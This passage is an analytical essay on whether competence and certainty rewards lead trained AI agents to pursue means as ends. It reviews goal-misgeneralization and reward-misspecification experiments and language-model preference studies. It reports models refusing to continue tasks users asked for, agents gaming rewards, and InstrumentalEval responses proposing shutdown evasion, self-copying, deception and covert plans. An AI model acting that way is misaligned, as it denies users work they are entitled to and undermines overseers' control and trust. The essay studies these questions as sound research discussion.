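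A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible choice. One common reward is

r = −(1 ÷ T) × (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities at each step. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. If a model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, H is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99%, H is 0.06 and the reward is higher. The formula takes no account of whether the favoured token is right.

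An early paper, *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), reports that models rewarded for confidence became better at reasoning, although the training never used the correct answers. This was somewhat surprising, because exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning usually encourage agents to be less predictable.

Longer training with certainty rewards gave worse results. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 programming problems. They compared four certainty rewards with a reward for programs that passed their tests. The model rewarded for passing tests improved steadily and solved 15.4% of the test problems after 100 steps. With the entropy reward above, accuracy peaked higher and sooner, at 16.6% after 30 steps, but then declined. With the related self-certainty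 reward, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from being equal, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

The models trained on certainty became more certain by giving shorter answers. Their answers averaged about 7,300 tokens early in training, but by step 100 the four certainty rewards had reduced them to between 731 and 1,049. Answers from the model trained on correctness were still about 5,300 tokens long. The certainty-trained models also repeated themselves more and used fewer words associated with reasoning. All the reward formulas average over the length of the answer, so they don't reward brevity directly, but working through a hard problem presumably involves more uncertainty than writing down a quick answer.

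Some of the early improvement may have come from answers getting slightly shorter. The researchers cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, not far above the initial average, so shorter answers were more likely to be finished. When they raised the limit to 16,000 tokens, the model trained on correctness was ahead by step 80, with 17.9% against 14.0% for the model trained on the entropy reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall across different methods, including ones that reward a model for giving its most frequent answer. They argue that all these rewards make a model more likely to give the answers it already tends to give. Suppose a model answers a question with 12 in 60% of its attempts and with 15 in the rest. Training will push it towards always answering 12, which raises its accuracy from 60% towards 100% if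 12 is right, but lowers it from 40% towards zero if 15 is right.

In their experiments, the timing of the collapse depended mainly on the model's initial beliefs and less on the choice of settings. Jin and colleagues found that the number of answers sampled per problem and the randomness of sampling also affected how fast the collapse happened. Neither team found that careful tuning made the rewards safe for long training runs.

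He et al., however, found that training on a small set of problems could avoid the collapse, even when the answers the model initially favoured were all wrong. Certainty rewards may therefore be useful for briefly adapting a model to a particular set of questions. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that these rewards are useful only to the extent that a model's confidence correlates with its accuracy.

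Other recent systems reward something closer to learning progress. In R-Zero, one model writes problems and another solves them. The problem-writer earns the most reward when the solver's confidence in its answer is about 50%. In CPMobius, a "coach" model is rewarded based on changes in a "player" model's performance. These rewards should discourage endless practice on problems already easy for the model. But an ambiguous question could also leave a solver evenly divided between answers, so R-Zero might reward bad problems as well as challenging ones. CURIOUS agents have a similar problem, since luck can be measured as progress.

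### Getting what the reward pays for

The bicycle agent, the agent on the ladder and the overconfident language models were all rewarded for behaviour their designers didn't want. This is reward misspecification. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the reward is right but the agent learns to pursue something else. A better learning algorithm wouldn't have fixed the bicycle agent's behaviour, since an agent that maximised its reward perfectly might have circled even more efficiently.

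These cases support the weak conclusion, but some of the support is indirect, because riding towards a goal and being certain are only loosely related to competence. Metoyer's agents, which neglected a locked door once they had a shortcut to their added rewards, are a closer match. We also can't estimate from these cases how often competence rewards go wrong, since researchers are more likely to write about an agent that rides in circles than about a bonus that worked as planned.

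These results provide no evidence for the strong conclusion, because the unwanted behaviour appeared while it was still being rewarded. Jin and colleagues did replace one certainty reward with a reward for correct programs partway through training, but they were testing whether the earlier training gave the model a head start, not whether the model still sought certainty for its own sake. They found that the earlier training made no significant difference. Even if the model's answers had stayed short, a simpler explanation would have been that it had almost stopped writing long answers, so the new reward had few chances to strengthen them.

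## Trained agents that keep pursuing a means

In goal misgeneralization, an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that led to high reward in training but no longer does. The most relevant cases here are those where that goal used to be a means to the rewarded one.

To show that an agent treats a means as an end, researchers have to test it in new conditions where pursuing the means no longer helps it earn the reward it was trained on, and see whether it still pursues the means skilfully. An agent that gets stuck in a corner doesn't count, because it has stopped working. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent could still have achieved the intended goal. They define goals purely by behaviour, so in their sense an agent can have a goal without representing it internally or wanting anything.

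### Surplus keys

The best-known example began as a proposal by Matthew Barnett in 2019. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in randomly generated mazes that contained keys and locked chests. The agent picked up each key it came across and used up one key to open each chest. It received a reward for every chest it opened but none for collecting keys.

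The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In a maze with six chests and three keys, each key can open a chest, so the agent should collect all three. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In a maze with three chests and six keys, the agent has no use for more than three keys.

The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chest. This delay reduced the chest's discounted value. The agent had learned with a discount factor of 0.999, so opening a chest 50 steps later lowers its value by about 5%. The top right corner of the screen showed the keys the agent was already carrying, and it occasionally did much worse by spending the rest of the episode trying to reach those keys instead of opening the remaining chests.

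Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because keys gave it more frequent feedback than chests. Selection might have made competence pleasant for a similar reason, as described earlier. But nobody had added a reward for keys, so an agent can evidently learn to pursue a means just because it kept leading to reward. If skill worked the same way, an agent might come to pursue it without any competence reward. Learning to pursue skill may be harder, though, because skill is not a visible object like a key.

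### Shields without monsters

In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent moved around a grid of apples, shields and monsters. It gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it was carrying a shield, the monster and the shield both disappeared. Picking up a shield earned no points, so the best plan was to collect shields while monsters remained, then switch to apples.

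The researchers trained one agent on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were present almost all the time and shields were nearly always worth having. They then tested it on episodes of 200 steps. It had often destroyed every monster by about step 25, but it kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Its behaviour was somewhere between always choosing shields over apples and collecting shields only when they were useful.

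Neither the key collector nor the shield collector could learn during its test. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that never stopped learning was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent was so clumsy that any improvement in its chopping increased its reward. Once it became skilled enough, it cleared the forest in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing.

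The tree-chopper is a better parallel for competence than the key collector, because it became so skilled at chopping that the skill harmed it. It also shows that further training can correct a goal that no longer earns reward. However, in a version where a cleared forest could not regrow, the agent still cut down every tree and had no way to recover.

### What later work found

More varied training solved much of the problem in these early experiments. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200 steps. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a platform game in which the coin was always at the far right. These agents learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Agents did much better if just 2% of their training levels had the coin in a random place.

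Designers can't always know which variations to include in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two ways of training an agent across many environments. The standard method maximises the agent's average reward. The alternative searches for environments where the agent has high regret, meaning it earns much less than the best possible policy would, and tries to reduce the worst case. Suppose surplus keys appear in one maze in a hundred, and a key collector loses half the available reward there. Its average loss is only 0.5%, which training might never correct, but its worst-case loss is 50%. In experiments on small grids, agents trained on average reward still pursued the wrong goal, while agents trained to reduce regret did so less. The regret methods did not always find the intended policy, so they don't fully remove the problem.

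In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to a goal when designers replace the reward that produced it. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve had a single goal, such as a red cross. The other 96 trained on one goal for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which one it reached first.

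The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on two goals still favoured the colour and shape of the first, even when the second shared neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

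Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the strong conclusion, because the old goal no longer gave any reward. But the mazes in the second stage contained only the new goal, so the agents never reached the old one and had no chance to learn that it had stopped being rewarded. A person who could no longer play FreeCell might also still like it. The agents' preferences were also for colours and shapes, not for getting better at something.

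### Could it be a habit?

A simple habit could produce the same behaviour as a goal. An agent that had only learned to move towards anything that looks like a key would also collect surplus keys. It would be especially likely to chase the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which an agent that wanted keys because it understood what they were would presumably have ignored.

One proposed check is to hand-code two agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible, and see which the trained agent resembles. If it moves like the key collector, it has learned the wrong goal in the behavioural sense. That resemblance wouldn't rule out a habit, though, since the simple rule "go to the nearest key" would also collect keys quite efficiently.

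Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal test. For a path τ through a grid, they calculate two probabilities:

- p_agent(τ), the average probability of the path if something were heading for one of the possible goals
- p_device(τ), its average probability if something were following one of many simple rules that link what it faces to its next move

A path counts as goal-directed if p_agent is greater than p_device. The researchers tried this test on paths they had built to represent different kinds of failure. The probability of being goal-directed was over 99.9% for a path that went efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 7% for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. They did not apply the test to the key collector, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. The test also compares paths only against very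 simple rules, so a more sophisticated habit could be classed as goal-directed.

Another finding suggests that even a trained agent's own estimate of value may not explain its behaviour. Like many reinforcement learning systems, the agent in the platform game had an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. This is a little like a person who keeps practising after she has stopped enjoying it, though nothing suggests that the critic's estimate involves any feeling.

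The difference between a habit and a goal may not matter much for safety, since an agent that competently does the wrong thing can cause harm either way. The distinction matters more for the comparison with people, because an agent that pursued competence as an end should look for unfamiliar opportunities to improve.

### Do language models pursue instrumental goals?

Some instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining access to more computers, are useful for almost any purpose. Many writers on AI safety therefore expect capable agents to pursue them. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues created a test called InstrumentalEval to see whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to do so.

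Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied this test to copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think that its developers had released from different stages of its training. The developers trained the model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. The test has 76 tasks in six categories, which include evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and deceiving people. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or more as instrumental. They also tested two versions of a larger model from the same family.

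| Stage of training | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 of 76 (25%) | 27 of 76 (36%) |
| After better and worse answers | 29 (38%) | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 (46%) | Not tested |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 (12%) | 17 (22%) |

These responses became more common before reinforcement learning began and early in it, then fell well below their starting level, so reinforcement learning did not steadily increase them. For the overall fall in the smaller model, Alparslan and colleagues report p-values of 0.015 and 0.009 in different parts of the paper for the same kind of test, but both are below the usual threshold of 0.05. The peak is less certain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. The researchers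 also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned for longer before answering, the judges may have seen less of their eventual proposals.

None of the six categories concerns becoming more skilled, so the test provides little evidence about a preference for competence, though it does measure something about how models complete assigned tasks. In one example, the model is put in charge of organising a climate conference and told to ensure its success. It is then asked how it would deal with sceptics who might disrupt the event, including through steps that people might not notice. A model that suggests a covert plan may be pursuing the assigned goal too eagerly, or it may be continuing the kind of story that people often write about scheming machines. Alparslan and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't establish an internal goal, and that a low one could mean only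 that the model had become less likely to express such plans.

### Do language models prefer difficult tasks?

A more direct way to look for a competence drive is to offer a model a choice between an easy task and a hard one. Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Opus 4 and described it in the system card, the report released with the model in May 2025. It gave the model pairs of tasks that differed in difficulty, subject and likely effect on the world, and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Anthropic then calculated a rating for each task from the model's choices over 75 rounds. Claude Opus 4 showed a weak preference for easier tasks. Its strongest preference was against doing harm. It ranked 87% of harmful tasks below the option of doing nothing, compared with 8% of tasks with a positive effect.

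In April 2026 Anthropic reported the opposite tendency in Claude Mythos Preview. The company used 3,600 tasks, most of them modelled on real requests, and had another language model score their difficulty from 0 to 10. Mythos Preview's preferences correlated with difficulty more strongly than those of any other model compared, and the correlation seemed stronger in more capable models. The two results don't show exactly how much changed in a year, because the tasks and scales differed.

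Difficult tasks in the 2026 set also tended to be novel (correlation 0.76) and complex (0.83), and Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantial tasks over trivial ones. For example, the model favored inventing languages, but much less so when Anthropic reduced the task to writing a simple vocabulary list. In one comparison, it chose to design an art installation about an animal's senses over a cheap water filter, though it acknowledged that the filter was more useful.

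This looks like the effectance of an animal that has tired of a familiar toy, but it is probably not a wish for lasting improvement. The model's weights do not change while it works on a task, so inventing one language leaves it no better at inventing the next. The preference is also not just a wish to be as helpful as possible. When the company asked the model which tasks would be most helpful, its ranking correlated at only 0.48 with its usual preferences, while most other changes of wording gave correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. Imitation is harder to rule out, because people often write that they love a challenging problem and hate routine work, and a model trained on their writing might choose accordingly.

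Persistence is the other main sign of mastery motivation in children, so a child who chose the hardest puzzle but soon abandoned it would not score highly. User reports suggest that Mythos Preview can lack this persistence. Several users told Anthropic that it had given up on a task, saying it was too difficult, and had refused to continue even after they replied several times. These reports are anecdotes, but Anthropic thinks there were too many to dismiss as isolated incidents.

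Other researchers have found that models avoid tedious work. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 language models chose between tasks and then had to do the ones they chose. They chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative. *Social Priors* (2026) describes avoiding tedium as the largest known preference in this kind of research. An agent that only enjoyed performing well should not mind alphabetising, which it can do almost perfectly. But the 20 models also preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they wrote when given no set task. The researchers call this "leisure"-seeking, though it seems closer to a preference for familiar work than for challenge. They argue that training objectives do not explain many of the preferences they found, which leaves imitation of human writing as one possible source.

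However, models don't simply copy what people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports how models played a potion-making game similar to the one Molinaro and colleagues gave to people. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose easy two-ingredient potions over four-ingredient ones more than people did. Most of the models also tended to return to the potion they had just tried. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like a person. The game tests interest in learning more directly than a list of tasks does, and most of the models showed less interest than the human players. All the models are from 2025, so a newer one might play differently.

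### The experiment that would test the strong conclusion

None of the researchers discussed so far has trained an agent on an explicit competence reward, removed the reward and measured what the agent then pursued. Someone may have done this in a lesser-known study.

Such an experiment could start with three groups of simulated robot arms, all rewarded for stacking cubes. One group would also earn a bonus for learning progress with any object it handled. Another would earn only the stacking reward. The third would receive bonuses of the same size at random, like the control group in Clay and colleagues' study of mental effort, in case extra reward alone changes what agents do. Every agent would need a memory of its recent attempts, because an agent with fixed weights and no memory couldn't improve during a test, and so couldn't pursue improvement.

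The researchers would then turn off the bonuses, fix the weights of half the agents in each group, and keep training the rest on stacking alone. They would put each agent in an unfamiliar room with cubes to stack and three new devices. The agent could learn to operate the first device with practice, the second would be easy from the start, and the third would respond at random. Using the devices would take time, earn no reward and teach the agent nothing about stacking. An agent that pursued improvement should prefer the first device, one that pursued good performance should prefer the second, and one that pursued unpredictability should prefer the third.

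The main measurement would be

D = (share of time the bonus group spends on the learnable device) − (share of time the stacking-only group spends on it).

If the shares were 12% and 4%, D would be 8 percentage points. The comparison should use agents that stack equally well, because a better stacker might have more spare time. The researchers could also jam the part of the device that an agent usually moved, to check whether it was acting only from habit.

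A positive D in the agents with fixed weights would show that the competence reward had left behind a tendency that carried over to new activities. The agents still in training would show how long that tendency lasted once it reduced their reward. If D soon fell to zero, they would resemble the tree-chopper but would have recovered faster. If D stayed high long after other useless behaviour had disappeared, that would be good evidence for the strong conclusion.

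Researchers could run a similar test on language models. They would reward some copies of a model for improving at unfamiliar puzzles and others only for correct answers. They would then stop the rewards and offer every copy choices between easy and hard tasks. *Social Priors* includes a useful variation, in which the model learns that nobody will read the result. Since all the copies would have learned from the same human writing, imitation alone couldn't explain a consistent difference between the two groups.

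## Whether the human case carries over to trained agents

Premise 3 of the argument from human mastery is that a competence reward relates to a designer's purpose as the competence drive relates to reproduction. Premise 4 is that what happened to people is likely to happen to artificial agents too. Both premises depend on which parts of a person correspond to which parts of an agent.

### Drives, rewards and goals

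An evolved drive is more like a reward than a goal. The pleasure of satisfying it makes a person more likely to repeat what she did, much as a competence reward makes an agent more likely to repeat the actions that led to it. An acquired value, such as a craftsman's dislike of shoddy work, is closer to a learned goal, because he learned it through experience and it now guides what he does.

| In people | In an artificial agent | Main difference |
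|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The designers' choice of reward | Designers have a purpose and can revise their choice quickly |
| Inborn pleasure in competence | Competence reward | The pleasure lasts for life, but engineers can remove the reward |
| Learning over a lifetime | Training run | Training often ends before the agent starts work |
| Acquired value | Learned goal | A person usually still enjoys acting on the value |

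Bob K. was still getting his inner reward whenever he won at FreeCell. By contrast, a company usually fixes a language model's weights before releasing it, and the model may then work for months without receiving any reward. Whatever it pursues during that time comes from its earlier training. So the fact that people seek mastery throughout their lives bears on the weak conclusion but provides little evidence about the strong one.

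Depression is perhaps the closest human equivalent to switching off the drive for competence, since one of its main symptoms is a loss of interest or pleasure in things a person used to enjoy. People with this symptom often give up their hobbies, which suggests that human competence-seeking depends on a continuing reward. But depression also brings tiredness and hopelessness, and either could make someone give up a hobby. A depressed person also keeps learning, so she can learn from repeated joyless attempts that the hobby isn't worth the trouble. A model with fixed weights can't learn this way, so it might keep seeking competence without the reward for longer than a person would.

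### Where an agent's goals come from

So far the comparison has treated rewards as fixed in advance, by selection or by a designer. But people make up many of their goals, such as setting the world record for cleaning windows, which selection can't have prepared anyone to want. Gershman suggests that an agent could generate its own objectives with a "subjective function", a rule for choosing goals based on the agent's state. At one level the agent chooses a goal, and at another it learns to reach that goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise.

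His proposed rule is to choose goals that will go better than expected. At each step, the agent's prediction error is

δ = R + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

where R is the reward for the current goal, γ is the discount factor, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of the future reward from a given situation. If the agent adds up the errors it expects on the way to a goal, discounting later ones, the estimates at the intermediate steps cancel. The total is V − V̂, the gap described earlier between the reward a goal will bring and the reward the agent expects.

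Suppose a doorway is two steps away, the agent earns a single reward of 1 for reaching it, and γ is 0.9. Reaching the doorway is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent expects only 0.3 because it hasn't learned the route, the doorway's attraction is the difference, 0.51. Once it has learned the route and expects 0.81, the attraction is zero and it looks for another goal.

The last two terms of δ have the same form as a potential-based bonus, with V̂ as the potential. So as long as V̂ stays fixed, pursuing prediction errors instead of reward changes which goals an agent chooses, but not the route it takes to a chosen goal. Gershman also argues that the agent could not easily cheat by treating everything as rewarding, because it would soon expect those rewards and the prediction errors would disappear.

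An agent like this would resemble people more closely than an agent with a fixed bonus for gripping objects. Its designers couldn't list its future goals in advance, and to stop it from inventing hobbies they would have to remove the rule that generates the rewards, not just the reward for one hobby. But while the rule was running, each new hobby would still earn a reward by the agent's own measure, so even an endless series of hobbies would support only the weak conclusion.

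Gershman describes a 2015 experiment by Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris in which people tended to head efficiently for a goal that had earlier brought a reward, even when this made their overall plan worse. This is slight evidence that people can keep pursuing a goal after the reasons for choosing it no longer hold. But Gershman acknowledges that his framework is not yet a practical algorithm, so it describes agents that someone might build rather than those now in use.

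### Must a capable mind value competence?

Premise 4 needs a mechanism that people and artificial agents share. One candidate is that skill helps with almost any goal, so perhaps any capable agent will come to want it for its own sake.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the same inference about curiosity in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He thinks people confuse three senses of curiosity: something they value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and investigating until it makes sense. A capable AI will probably need the behaviours, but it could produce them by reasoning that it needs to understand the world to reach its goals. Similarly, a robot with no fear of death can avoid being hit by a truck because it couldn't fetch the coffee afterwards. Soares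 claims only that needing the behaviours doesn't prove that AI systems will have anything like human drives.

The argument extends easily to competence. Suppose a robot has N boxes left to stack, and another hour of practice would save d seconds on each of them. If it cares only about finishing soon, it should practise when

N × d > 3,600.

If an hour of practice lets a robot stack each box 10 seconds faster, practising with 1,000 boxes left saves almost three hours of work. With 200 boxes left, it saves only 33 minutes, so a robot that values skill only as a way to finish sooner should stop practising and stack. A robot that valued skill for its own sake might keep practising even with one box left. Early in the job, both robots would practise, so an observer couldn't tell them apart.

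Soares is answering people who expect a drive to appear because it would be useful. Designers who add a competence reward have already supplied something like the drive, but training may or may not turn it into a value. His argument still suggests that an agent that understands its situation might instead practise only to earn the reward, in which case it should stop when it learns that the reward is gone.

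One reader replied to Soares by asking how a mind becomes able to do this reasoning. A superintelligence could plan to investigate whatever it needed to know, but a beginner can't, and curiosity gives it frequent rewards and lets it improve through play until it can plan well. This fits the simulations described earlier, in which a reward for searching helped agents with limited foresight but not those that could plan far enough ahead. If the reply is right, agents are most likely to acquire a competence drive early in training. They might keep it even after they learn to reason, since Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their preference for an early goal after millions of steps of training on another.

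Another reader argued that play and curiosity reflect the limitations of animals. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's brain. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and adjust to its new body within minutes. A fleet of robots could also pool its experience, so no single robot would need to explore much. Artificial agents do surprisingly well even with a very crude method, usually taking the action they rate highest and occasionally a random one. The best strategy for a fleet might look like the opposite of curiosity. Each robot would stick to one theory about the world until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared network would learn from the result.

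Each kitten has to learn for itself, but a trained agent can start with experience copied from another. This is a strong reason to doubt that every capable agent will develop a competence drive on its own. The objection is weaker when designers deliberately reward competence, as they often do for tasks where nobody has useful experience to copy. Copying could also make an unwanted drive more of a problem, because a company that copies a network into its robots copies the network's preferences into all of them.

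### Which comes first, empowerment or curiosity?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on theories of the brain, have discussed which basic drives a learner needs. They agree that powerful artificial agents will need some kind of intrinsic motivation, at least early in training. Byrnes suggests this motivation might fade once an agent can work out why knowledge and power are useful.

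In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that the main driver of human intelligence is empowerment, and treats curiosity as a means to it. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result, it is

E = log₂ n,

where n is the number of different situations the agent can bring about within a given time. An agent locked in a room where its actions change nothing has an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0. One that can reach any of four rooms has 2 bits, and a key to four more rooms raises this to 3 bits. Cannell thinks empowerment also explains why video games are fun, since they offer an exaggerated version of the influence people enjoy having.

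Byrnes thinks a curious agent doesn't need a separate drive for empowerment, because once it has learned how the world works, it can conclude that keys and money are useful. But he worries that an agent driven by curiosity alone might ignore the world and spend forever studying Rule 110, a simple rule for colouring rows of squares that produces endlessly complicated patterns. He therefore thinks it would also need a drive to pay attention to people, as he believes human babies have. Cannell replies that empowerment avoids this problem because it rewards influence over the world, and that babies hear so much speech that they don't need a special drive to learn from it.

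Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about play. Byrnes doubts that a young animal could work out that fighting practice will give it more options as an adult, so he thinks a more specific inborn drive makes it wrestle. He seems right to doubt this, but a general reward for influencing things could also make wrestling fun without any such calculation. Cannell acknowledges that some data from Atari games and *Minecraft* fit a desire for information better than a desire for empowerment. Neither view has decisive evidence.

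The disagreement affects what to expect after mastery, because a reward for learning fades and a reward for empowerment doesn't. The agent with the key keeps its 3 bits for as long as it has the key. If the human drive is mostly curiosity, people should keep taking up new hobbies beyond what is useful. If it is mostly empowerment, they should also keep abilities and options they will never use. People do both, and designers can build an agent that does either. The human case is therefore a poor guide to an artificial agent unless the agent's reward resembles the human one.

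### Did evolution fail?

A broader dispute is whether human evolution should worry AI designers at all. One side, including Soares, follows Hubinger and colleagues in treating human values as a case of inner misalignment, a mismatch between what evolution selected for and what people want. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't start to pursue it, but invented condoms instead.

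The blogger dynomight reports that learning where human motives come from reduces one's interest in satisfying them by "essentially zero". The same holds for competence, since people can understand why a drive to improve might have evolved and still spend the evening playing FreeCell.

Cannell takes the opposite view in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He judges evolution by its results and ignores what individual people think about. He calculates that humans score more than 10,000 for reproductive success if a typical species of great ape scores 1. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants. The size of the human population is stronger evidence than the lack of ruins, because we would also find no ruins if no earlier species had become intelligent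 enough to build anything.

A reader objected that Cannell was using the wrong score. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not they increase the population. For example, suppose people without a certain gene have 2.2 − 0.4p children on average, where p is the share of people who carry it, and carriers have 0.1 more. In this simplified model, a population needs about two children per person to replace itself. Carriers always have more children, so the gene spreads. When everyone has it, the average is 2.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.9, and the population shrinks. On this view, evolution failed to align people because they knowingly pass up many chances to make their own genes more common.

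Cannell replied that humans have succeeded by any reasonable measure, and that selection also acts on groups and species. His critic answered that selection between species is much weaker than selection between genes within a species. The critic has the better account of natural selection, but Cannell's point that humans have succeeded still matters to a designer. The drive that produced FreeCell streaks presumably also helped to produce farming and medicine, which allowed the human population to grow. Similarly, a company might be delighted with a robot that spent an hour a day inventing grips if it also stacked ten times as many boxes as its predecessor.

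dynomight offers a useful way to combine the two views, by asking how well people pursue the motives that evolution gave them, as well as how well those motives add up to fitness. The essay scores modern people out of ten on the seven evolved motives mentioned earlier. The average is 8.2, though dynomight admits to having made up the numbers. People do much worse at pursuing fitness itself. Donating sperm or eggs would be an extraordinarily effective way to spread one's genes (one Dutch donor may have about 1,000 biological children), but hardly anyone wants to do it for that reason.

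If competence rewards work the same way, the weak conclusion predicts that agents will pursue the reward well but serve the designer's purpose less reliably. It also suggests that designers should worry more about whether following a competence reward will keep serving the intended task than about whether agents will learn to follow it.

### Pope's objection

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that evolution is too different from AI training to be a useful precedent. The "sharp left turn" is the hypothesis that an AI system's abilities will suddenly improve while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. One of the argument's two parts concerns human values and bears directly on premise 4.

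Pope points out that brains learn much faster than evolution changes genes. He assumes two brain updates per second and 20-year generations, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per brain for each step of evolution. Almost everything an animal learned disappears when it dies, and evolution can't correct an animal's mistakes while it is alive. Developers of large models, by contrast, put most of their computing power into a single training run, in which gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's weights slightly to improve its score. They can also watch the run and intervene.

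Pope argues that if we understand why evolution went wrong, and the same cause is absent from AI development, evolution shouldn't affect our forecasts at all. He compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they use landmines as hubcaps. A sensible manufacturer learns nothing from this except not to use landmines.

He also rejects the idea that evolution trained people on the savannah and then deployed them in cities. People learn throughout their lives, so a modern child is a new training run with an old reward system. She learns what feels good in the city where she grows up, rather than bringing goals learned on the savannah.

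This objection is largely correct, and it rules out the popular use of the human case as an example of goal misgeneralization. Nobody who plays FreeCell today learned a goal in the ancestral environment and then kept it in the modern one. But in Pope's description, an old reward still produces unexpected behaviour when a new learner follows it in a new environment. This is reward misspecification, and it can happen whenever engineers reuse a reward that worked elsewhere. Metoyer's agents with the shortcut are a small artificial example.

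Byrnes reaches the same result without evolution in a thought experiment. A thoughtful designer wrote the human drives by hand 100,000 years ago. She wanted people to explore their surroundings, so she made exploration pleasant. She tested her design on the savannah and it worked. She would probably still be surprised to find people today exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen without leaving the house. This answers Pope's point about evolution's peculiar process, but not his point that developers can intervene, because Byrnes's designer leaves her creations alone for 100,000 years.

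*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would also exclude nearly every other argument from precedent, since the mechanism in one case seldom applies exactly to another. A precedent whose mechanism differs can still be weak evidence, particularly when we aren't sure we understand the mechanism. But Pope's standard does improve the argument, because it requires anyone who cites evolution to say which mechanism is supposed to carry over.

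Pope thinks learning within a lifetime is a better comparison for AI training. If so, the best human evidence that trained agents will usually turn a rewarded means into a lasting end comes from people who were once paid for effort or skill. Paying people for effort made them choose slightly harder unpaid tasks soon afterwards, while paying them for an activity they already enjoyed often made them less interested in it. Neither result suggests that trained agents will usually form such lasting ends.

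### Other differences between people and trained agents

Engineers can see and change what earns reward, so they can limit a competence reward more easily than anyone can limit a human drive, provided that somebody notices the problem. An agent that practises too much may look diligent, especially if its designers measure its skill more carefully than its useful work. Removing the reward doesn't necessarily remove a goal the agent has already learned, so engineers might have to train the agent further and then check that the goal is gone.

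A language model may choose challenging tasks because it imitates human writing, even if nobody has rewarded it for competence. The forecast in premise 4 could then come true for a reason that isn't part of the argument, because the model would have copied a human attitude instead of acquiring one through a similar reward. Anyone trying to change the attitude would need to know its source, since turning off a competence bonus wouldn't change an attitude learned from books.

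Models may also influence one another. dynomight worries that if artificial agents exchange messages, the ideas that spread among them will be those that are good at spreading, whatever the agents' designers wanted. A taste for useless skills could in principle survive this way after all rewards for it had stopped, as hobbies survive partly because enthusiasts recruit each other. There is no evidence yet that agents pass on such a taste.

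All humans have roughly the same inborn reward system, so billions of people resemble billions of training runs with one reward function. We can learn a lot from them about how that system behaves in villages, cities and online games, but much less about how a different system would behave. Other animals help a little, because rats, monkeys and otters also explore or play, but they are related to us and none of them can think about what its drives are for.

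Many people who understand that the competence drive evolved for other reasons are still glad, on reflection, to have it. A pianist would probably refuse a pill that took away all her pleasure in improving. People are less protective of drives they dislike; some take drugs to suppress their appetite, for example. The human competence drive may last partly because people protect it.

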